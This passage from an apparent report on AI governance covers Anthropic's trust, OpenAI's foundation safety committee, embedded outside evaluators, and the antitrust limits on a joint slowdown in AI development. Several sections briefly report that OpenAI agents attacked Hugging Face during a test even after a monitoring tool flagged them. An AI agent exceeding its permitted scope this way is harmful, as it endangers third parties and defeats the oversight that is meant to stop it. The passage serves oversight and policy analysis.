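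Some of those holders might have good reason to want that. Index funds, which buy shares in nearly every large company, are likely to own a growing part of Anthropic. A disaster that cost the world $1tn would hurt their other investments too, so in principle they should accept less risk than a shareholder who owned only Anthropic. Under the present structure, their views have no more effect than those of anyone else outside the founders' group.

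Gadinis thought the trust could hold Anthropic to account on AI safety only to a limited extent, according to Head Topics. The disputed release suggests why, since the trustees can replace some of the board's directors but can't make the decision themselves, and the founders could respond by trying to abolish the trust. Nobody outside the company has to approve either step.

The trust will matter more when the founders leave. If the number of founders in their joint company stays below three for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear. The trust's share has no expiry date. After the transition, Anthropic would elect its board in three groups for three-year terms, so that a new investor could not quickly replace the directors elected by shareholders. The founders' departure may be many years away, and Mowshowitz expects them to keep control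 until well after the period that Anthropic considers most important for AI.

He also doubts that the trustees are the right people to judge a dangerous model, and calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Lichtenberg lists four trustees and one empty seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health organization, and Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke formerly chaired the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. They are used to weighing large risks, and judging how much harm is acceptable does not require technical training. But unlike Paul Christiano, an early trustee, none of them has made a career in AI safety, so they would depend on others to tell them how likely the harm was.

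## OpenAI's foundation: a board under conditions set by attorneys general

OpenAI has a committee with explicit power to halt the release of a model, which Anthropic is not known to have. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. The attorneys general of Delaware and California made the committee's power a condition of letting OpenAI reorganize in 2025. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had found that their legal powers could have little effect in practice.

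### How the board lost in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors had no vote. The directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people) benefits all of humanity.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal authority to do this. Five days later, Altman was chief executive again and three of the four directors had lost their seats.

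The board depended on employees and investors who had no vote in its decisions. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Many of them had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at an $86bn valuation of the company. Those investors wanted Altman back, and OpenAI needed their money. Even Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the letter.

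Microsoft had committed about $13bn to OpenAI, supplied its computing power and had a licence to its technology. It offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who followed him. If the directors had held out, most of the staff could have continued the same work at Microsoft, whose board had no duty to OpenAI's mission. The directors would have kept control of a nearly empty company without making AI development any safer.

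A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted over product safety. Employees might accept a board's decision to delay one model more easily than the loss of a popular chief executive, since they would keep their jobs and most of the value of their shares. But a board can only stop a release it knows about, and Helen Toner, another of the four directors, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

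### Why attorneys general had a say

The dismissal and Altman's return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing it in October 2024. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the group of "serious misconceptions". After pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

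The attorneys general drew their authority from charity law. A charity has no shareholders who can sue if its directors misuse its assets, so the law gives the state that responsibility. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California also applies its law to nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets there.

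Jennings and Bonta had leverage over OpenAI because it wanted to reorganize a business that a charity controlled, and they could have gone to court to stop it. They have no such leverage over Anthropic or Google, which no charity has ever controlled. Charity law also does not empower an attorney general to license AI models.

The reorganization went ahead in October 2025. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the company, worth $130bn at the time, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. It also holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove all the company's directors.

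### Directors who may not consider profit

Delaware's announcement and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which Bonta's office and OpenAI signed, set out the conditions. On most matters the company's directors balance interests, as Anthropic's do. But on safety and security they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

This duty is much stricter than the one Anthropic's directors have. In the earlier worked example, a developer that considered only its own finances would accept up to a 1% chance of disaster. Directors who considered only humanity's interests would accept up to 0.3% or 2%, depending on how much the release was worth to society. On paper, the rule corrects the company's incentives whether they lead it to take too much risk or too little.

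Directors could still find reasons to consider financial effects. They might argue that OpenAI needs revenue to stay ahead of less careful rivals, or that the foundation can spend its wealth on medical research. If news of a delay reduced OpenAI's value by 5%, the foundation would lose about $6.5bn at the 2025 valuation, and a director could sincerely regard that as a loss to humanity. The memorandum contains no guidance on how to treat such arguments and no limit on risk. A court would struggle to judge whether directors had accepted too much risk, though it could probably tell whether they had discussed the share price.

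### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee's job was to make recommendations, and Altman was a member. Fortune (2024) reported that he left the committee that September and that it gained authority to delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

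The attorneys general required the committee to stay with the foundation rather than move to the company. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and a contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards and halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's chief executive decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but the committee can overrule him. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But they made those powers harder to remove quietly, because the foundation must notify California before materially changing them.

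The committee's power over training and internal use is less clear. The memorandum mentions halting only for releases. The approval right might cover a dangerous training run, depending on the contract and on what counts as an action "relating to safety and security". This matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before the company faced any decision about release.

The committee's independence is also limited. Its chair may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend all of its meetings and receives the information its directors get. The other members may sit on both boards. The memorandum required the foundation to add one more director from outside the company's board within a year, and it did so about six weeks before the deadline. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical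 assessment of the agreement's first year. Most of the foundation's directors would therefore be voting on their own dismissal if it considered removing the company's directors for neglecting safety.

Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, and the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

### What the states can see and stop

The attorneys general gave themselves much weaker powers than they secured for the committee:

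| Event | Role of the foundation | What the attorneys general are entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a model | Its committee can halt the release | No specific notice |
| Training or internal use | Its committee oversees the work, but its power to halt it is less clear | No specific notice |
| Material change to the committee's authority | Its board decides | Advance notice |
| Change in the company's control or mission | It must consent | At least 21 days' notice to California |
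| Moving a headquarters out of California | It must consent | At least 21 days' notice to California |

OpenAI must therefore notify California before it moves its offices, but not before it releases a model that reaches the highest danger threshold OpenAI has set. The attorneys general could have asked for notice of such releases too, and giving it would have taken OpenAI little effort.

Kolter has the right to observe board meetings, but the states do not. Bonta's office can meet senior company staff every quarter and members of a foundation committee twice a year. It can hire experts at the foundation's expense only to review changes that require 21 days' notice, so the foundation does not have to pay for an expert to examine a model's test results.

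If OpenAI broke the agreement, California could take the company to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The state could also argue that its consent to the reorganization was no longer valid if OpenAI had given it false information.

### What the committee did in 2026

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in spring 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit. He said that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring. He added that requests for more information had held up other models. All of these delays happened before Astra.

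InfoCom, relaying a TechCrunch report, described the committee as having the final say on releases like Astra's. Yet OpenAI did not mention the committee when it explained on 1 September why it considered Astra safe enough to release, and no vote, dissent or statement of reasons appears to be public. The committee presumably approved the release or chose not to stop it, but the public cannot tell what evidence it considered or whether it asked for changes. Its part in the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is just as unclear. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes an explanation from OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, but nothing from the committee.

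In July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was reviewing the Hugging Face attack with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". On 27 June a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity by the agents, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Stopping the test then might have prevented the attack, but as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the decision never reached the committee. A committee of part-time directors can't supervise every such decision, but it could require staff to stop a test whenever certain warnings appear.

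In September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee, to its board and the committee. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will withdraw from all model evaluations there, so those evaluations will lose the technical knowledge that the committee gained.

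In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but warned that these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. If such a catastrophe had only a one in ten chance of killing any given person, that person's risk of death from it over the year would be 0.4%, or 40 times Britain's upper limit for members of the public near a nuclear plant.

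He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee is hard to judge by that standard because it does not publish its decisions.

### What the attorneys general did after the incidents

Neither Jennings nor Bonta is publicly known to have tried to delay Astra. Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He and other attorneys general also urged Congress to regulate large AI models immediately, which suggests that they did not think their own powers were enough. In early November, Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that Delaware had also served a subpoena.

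California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Bonta alleged that the company had knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that the attack was the foreseeable result. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. These claims do not depend on OpenAI's origins as a charity, so California could bring similar ones against any developer. They also concern past conduct, whereas the 2025 conditions were meant to prevent harm.

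Fifteen states that had no part in the 2025 agreement had already gone further in one respect. In an August letter, they told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could show the testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They cited consumer protection and privacy law, but the letter was not a court order, and OpenAI decided for itself which work to pause.

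### Musk v. OpenAI and who may enforce the mission

If the attorneys general do nothing, hardly anyone else can enforce OpenAI's charitable mission. Members of the public generally cannot sue a charity for straying from its purpose, and donors usually cannot unless they attached conditions to their gifts.

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38m, tested whether a donor could do it. He argued that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, "stole a charity" by turning it into a business. He asked the court to remove both men, undo the restructuring and return more than $130bn to the nonprofit (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that it had not promised to remain a nonprofit in return for his gifts, and that he was trying to sabotage a competitor of his own company, xAI.

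On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, because he had known of the conduct he was suing over as early as 2021. The judge agreed and dismissed his claims. The verdict concerned only the deadline, so it did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Law professors Daniel Hemel and John Coates testified at the trial that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

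Musk promised to appeal, but the appeal that International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) described in July was in a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. So far, the attorneys general are the only outsiders who have made OpenAI change its plans on the basis of its charitable mission.

The lawsuit, brought by a competitor, still provided some accountability because Kolter revealed under questioning that the committee had made two requests for delay. Neither the committee nor OpenAI had any duty to publish them.

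### Company law with a public supervisor

Jennings said the agreement "requires primacy for safety and security". Some critics of the restructuring also welcomed parts of the agreement. Not For Private Gain called the directors' duty to consider only the mission on safety questions "a critical foundational requirement". The duty and the committee's veto go beyond what company law requires and what Anthropic has adopted. A state can also enforce them in court, unlike a promise in a safety framework.

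The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, considered the foundation's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony that the committee has delayed several models has since weakened that objection, although outsiders don't know how serious the problems were. The committee has not publicly stopped a release that OpenAI's managers were determined to make, so its power is untested in the cases where it would matter most.

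The agreement also did nothing about the weaknesses that defeated the board in 2023. OpenAI still depends on its employees, investors and suppliers of computing power. If the committee blocked an important model and hundreds of engineers threatened to leave, the committee would have a better legal position than the old board had. Investors could not claim they had expected profit to come first, and an attorney general might support the committee in court, but neither advantage could make the engineers stay.

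Public supervision gives people outside the company some say, since voters in both states elect their attorneys general. But the two states have only about 41 million residents, while OpenAI's models could affect more than eight billion people. The states' residents also have mixed interests. The first condition in California's memorandum is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in the state. According to the Los Angeles Times, investment in AI, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, has helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California sued anyway, which is some evidence that its financial interest does not control its decisions.

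The attorneys general may not have the same leverage again. OpenAI needed them not to oppose its reorganization, and now that it has reorganized, they can mostly just enforce the terms they obtained. The memorandum has no expiry date, but a later attorney general and OpenAI could agree to end it, and the text doesn't require them to ask the public first.

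## The proposed slowdown: an agreement among competitors under antitrust law

Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's foundation has any power over a rival that keeps developing AI. Both companies have complained that stopping alone puts them at a disadvantage, and in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers slow down together. But antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, whatever their reasons.

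### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. His first reason was that AI systems had been speeding up the development of their successors since roughly the summer. His second was that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July would, in his view, have been catastrophic if they had been more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he did not explain how he arrived at this forecast.

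Amodei thought that earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now believes that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He does not want to halt training, and proposed three steps that need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. These embedded evaluators check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
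2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second raises antitrust problems, and the law firm Holland & Knight points to a footnote in which Amodei acknowledged that some of it would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". In the firm's example, developers might agree that a model able to exploit software flaws at a certain success rate must pass specified safety checks before its developer trains it further or releases it. Developers could also limit the computing power they use for training, or the use of AI to improve AI.

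Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Altman also promised to admit embedded evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Neither endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. OpenAI has reported talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the companies have not announced a joint limit.

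On 30 November, Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and described what Anthropic had done on its own. The company delayed training its next model by six weeks. It also now bars any new model that advances the frontier from helping to develop later models for 14 days, except in safety work, so that people have time to study the model first. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

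There is little sign that Anthropic's restraint persuaded Google to hold anything back. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases don't prove that Google ignored the appeal, since pacing allows for progress and Google may have trained the models earlier.

### Why neither of two companies might slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the problem in July, by which time more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they cooperate than if neither does.

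Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers A and B compete for $20bn in profit. They split it equally if they move at the same pace. If only one slows down, the faster company earns $16bn and the slower one $4bn. Each company that races also adds a 4% chance of a disaster, which would cost each of them $100bn because new rules and public anger would hurt both. After subtracting those expected losses, the average results are:

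| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gains $10bn, B gains $10bn | A gains nothing, B gains $12bn |
| A races | A gains $12bn, B gains nothing | A gains $2bn, B gains $2bn |

A earns $2bn more by racing, whether B slows down or races. B faces the same choice, so both race and earn $2bn each instead of the $10bn each would have earned if both had slowed down.

The table leaves out losses to everyone else. If a disaster would also cost the rest of the world $1tn, the rest of the world loses about $80bn on average when both companies race and $40bn when only one does. One company's slowdown would halve the public's expected loss but cost that company $2bn. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a single developer's pause would accomplish little. As with Anthropic's dropped pledge, however, this is true of the public's risk only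 if rivals become more dangerous in response.

Each company would slow down without any agreement if it thought that its own racing added more than a 6% chance of disaster, because it would then expect to lose more than the $6bn in extra profit. Alternatively, a penalty of more than $2bn for racing would make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival did. Embedded evaluators could help detect racing, but the power to impose the penalty would have to come from a contract between the companies or from a law.

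Real developers make this choice repeatedly, so they might learn to match each other's restraint without a formal deal. They also have more than one rival and cannot observe each other's training runs. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead. He estimated that US models lead Chinese ones by no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so a long slowdown by American companies alone might let Chinese developers catch up.

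### What the embedded evaluators can see

Anthropic took on its first evaluators quickly. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and try to make them misbehave. On 15 October it said that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

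The evaluators are divided into three tiers with different rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Only METR is in the top tier. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set out in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

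These terms are better than the ones the companies first wanted. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR responded with its own conditions, including private interviews with staff and openness about the limits on access.

METR's team still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the details of model architecture. The first two exclusions are easy to defend, but the third is harder, because a model's design can affect whether its reasoning appears in text that people can read, and companies rely on that text to catch dangerous behaviour. Mowshowitz concludes that developers have given evaluators some access, but not the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. It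 is less clear how far OpenAI has carried out its own pledge.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank cannot send its supervisors away, whereas Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, as Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Six people also cannot follow everything that some 5,300 employees do. The NRC's power to close plants backed INPO's inspectors in the nuclear industry, but METR has no comparable backing. METR can still embarrass Anthropic by publishing what it finds.

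### Whether the evaluators are independent

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other critics say METR is too close to Anthropic. Part of this criticism is well documented. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that other staff came from the companies they now evaluate. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

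The claims about money are weaker. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it makes significant use of free access to their models. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its policy was once less strict, and Barnes wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a series of forum posts, that METR was open to limited donations from such employees.

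The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, partly funds METR. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. A widely read social media post claimed that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, ultimately help pay for METR's work. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim but said Protos had not checked it. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive said the shares had not literally gone to his organization.

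None of this shows that Anthropic pays METR. If a charity that owns Anthropic shares supports METR, a favourable evaluation could raise the share price and leave the charity with more to give away. That conflict of interest would be worth disclosing, but it would be much weaker than one created by a direct payment.

Accenture has a plainer conflict of interest, because Anthropic funds its evaluation work directly and Accenture also helps its corporate clients adopt Claude. Each company expects to invest at least $1bn over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The American Conservative misstates this as a $1bn payment from Anthropic to Accenture. Anthropic says that in the long term the money for evaluation should come from pooled or government sources. On the day the deal was announced, more than 100 AI researchers published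 a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine.

An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still have reasons to please it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found that the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organizations, do not cover recent employment at a developer or pending job offers. The rules also cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. A law that guaranteed access would largely remove that last incentive, but a voluntary arrangement would not.

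### How a court would analyse a pacing agreement

A developer can admit evaluators without coordinating with its competitors, so doing so raises few antitrust questions. But an agreement among competitors on the pace of development would have to comply with Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts have long read this to cover only unreasonable restraints.

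A court would first ask whether there was an agreement. Anthropic may delay its own model for any reason, and OpenAI may independently do the same, but they risk liability if they exchange assurances. Even an offer that nobody accepts can lead to enforcement. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Valassis, a printer of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had told investors on a public call how it would price if its only rival cooperated. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. That statement is similarly conditional, although an open appeal for public policy is very different from a hint about prices.

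Developers are much freer to lobby together than to agree on a slowdown themselves. In a 1961 case about railroads campaigning against truckers, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors from jointly seeking a law, even one that would hurt their rivals. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis could therefore ask Congress together to limit the pace of AI development, but they could not privately agree to adopt the same limit while they waited for Congress to respond.

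If a court found an agreement, it would next decide how closely to examine it. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without hearing any justification, including price-fixing and bare agreements to restrict output. Felstead warns that a court might also condemn a joint pause this way, because rivals would be promising one another not to build or sell new models.

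The developers would argue that a pause is not an ordinary restriction on output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason even though the colleges had limited output, because teams must agree on some rules to have a sport at all. Developers could say that safe AI similarly requires cooperation. But each developer can build and sell a model without the others' consent, whereas a football team needs another team to agree to play.

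Even if that argument succeeded, the court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, and judges could not reopen the question for each industry. The Court added that many products can cause serious harm, and that exempting dangerous ones would amount to repealing the statute.

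Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward an AI slowdown agreement, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who have bought nothing from the companies. The difference is real, since a client who hires a cheap engineer can at least compare reputations, while someone who dies in an epidemic that a model helped cause never chose the model. But people hurt when a badly built bridge collapses did not choose the engineer either, and the Court knew that when it ruled.

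The penalties would discourage most company lawyers from testing whether such an agreement is legal. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so customers who proved that a delayed model had cost them $500m would be owed $1.5bn. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges over the worst agreements. Even if the federal government promised not to sue, state attorneys general and customers still could.

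### Three ways to organize a pause

The legal risk depends on how the developers design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger.

The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, under public pressure but without a commitment, and high if all of them sign a contract to stop. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

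If METR worked inside several developers at once, it could end up in the auditor's role. It would know each company's plans, and a court might ask whether the companies were using it to coordinate. METR could reduce that risk by publishing its findings and letting each developer decide how to respond.

Felstead also notes that the terms that make a pause effective make it legally dangerous. In the earlier example, companies would keep to a slowdown only if someone could verify it and impose a penalty of more than $2bn for racing. A contract with those terms would be excellent evidence of an agreement to restrict output.

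### Smog controls and diesel tanks

Antitrust authorities have twice taken action against carmakers for agreeing on the pace of a technology. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over devices that reduce smog. The companies had agreed in the 1950s to share patents on the devices, supposedly to speed up work on a public health problem. The government alleged that they had used this cooperation to slow the work. One device could have gone into cars nationwide for the 1962 model year, but the companies allegedly agreed to wait until 1963 and to tell California that they could not install exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After California approved devices from independent manufacturers, the carmakers installed exhaust controls on their 1966 models.

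The companies settled later in 1969 without a trial and without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on whether the agreement was illegal. They promised to license existing patents on pollution controls without charge and not to agree again to delay such controls.

The European Commission did reach a decision in a similar case. Diesel cars can clean their exhaust with a liquid called AdBlue, and a larger tank lets a car use more of it between refills. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group discussed tank sizes and average AdBlue consumption at technical meetings. They assured one another that none would clean exhaust much better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875m, and spared Daimler because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before punished a cartel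 solely for restricting technical development, without any price-fixing.

Both agreements delayed a technology that protected the public, while a pacing agreement would delay one that might endanger it. This difference strengthens the moral case for a pacing agreement and might matter to a prosecutor deciding whether to sue, but it matters less to a court that condemns restrictions on output outright. The smog case also shows why officials distrust such agreements. The carmakers had described their cooperation as in the public interest, and devices built by outsiders were the only reason California learned that faster progress was possible. If every leading AI developer joined a slowdown, a regulator might have no such outsider to compare them with.

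The Commission objected to only some of what the German carmakers did together. It accepted their work on a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank and on quality standards for the liquid, because this work did not stop any company from cleaning exhaust better than its rivals.

### Which kinds of cooperation carry the most risk

The same distinction helps rank what AI developers might do together. The ranking below is approximate because no court has ruled on any of these arrangements for frontier AI.

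| Kind of cooperation | Legal risk in the US | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing data on attacks and dangerous behaviour | Low | Each company still decides what to build and when |
| Developing common safety tests | Low to moderate | Companies compete on products, though a biased test could favour one of them |
| Agreeing on thresholds that trigger safeguards | Moderate, or high if a threshold stops releases | Competitors influence when a rival can sell its product |
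| Agreeing to delay releases | High | Customers wait longer because competitors agreed that they should |
| Agreeing to cap the growth of capabilities | Highest | Competitors stop competing on the quality of their main product |

Companies can share threat data safely only if they limit it to threats. A company gives away little about its business plans by warning that criminals have found a way around a model's restrictions. But if it warns that its next model can do something dangerous and will be ready in March, rivals learn how fast they need to move.

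Common tests are also mostly lawful, as industries have written safety standards together for more than a century. But a company can use a standard to harm a rival. In the 1970s, officials of a company that made boiler safety devices helped produce a letter from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which writes the US boiler code. The letter suggested that a competitor's device was unsafe, and the company's salespeople showed it to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* describes a similar risk for AI, where a developer that helps set a threshold can influence whether a competitor's model meets it.

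Antitrust risk is higher when competitors agree on thresholds, because thresholds can control what a company may sell. Developers who agree only on how to measure a dangerous ability can each still choose how to respond. But if they agree not to release any model above a certain score until it passes further checks, they have jointly delayed a product, even if they call the arrangement a standard. Holland & Knight advise that a court would view an agreement to slow capabilities collectively very differently from an agreement to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own schedule.

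A cap on capabilities is the measure antitrust law is most likely to forbid. It might last for years and would apply to what developers compete over most, whereas a delay has an end date and customers eventually get the model. A cap would also do the most to slow frontier development, so it fits Amodei's aim best.

### What right competitors would have to set the limit

If Congress or the courts removed the legal obstacle, the developers would still have to explain why they should choose the pace. They know more about their models than anyone else, and each already has the right to slow its own work. But a joint limit would affect people who have not agreed to it. Patients might wait longer for a drug that a better model could have helped to discover, and people exposed to attacks might still face more danger than they would accept.

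A joint limit would also not fully correct the companies' incentives. In the two-company example, an agreement removes the pressure to race, but the companies still count only their own $200bn of losses from a disaster, not the $1tn other people would lose. They could therefore accept too much risk, like the single developer in the first worked example. They might also slow down more than the risk justifies, since companies that agree to improve their products slowly can save money on research and keep charging for old models.

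Il Foglio describes Amodei's plan as a way of raising rivals' costs, in which Anthropic accepts a burden it can bear and then asks governments to impose it on everyone else. The American Conservative similarly warns that heavy rules would crush small companies. Even if both are right about Anthropic's interest, the danger could still be real, and a rule that applied only to the largest training runs would not reach most small companies. But their suspicion is a good reason not to let the leading developers set the limit, because outsiders could not tell whether they had chosen it for safety or for their own advantage.

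*Professional Engineers* supports the same conclusion, because the Supreme Court held that competitors could not decide on the public's behalf that competition was too dangerous, and it left any exception to Congress. Felstead considers the cleanest solution to be a statute that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its rivals.

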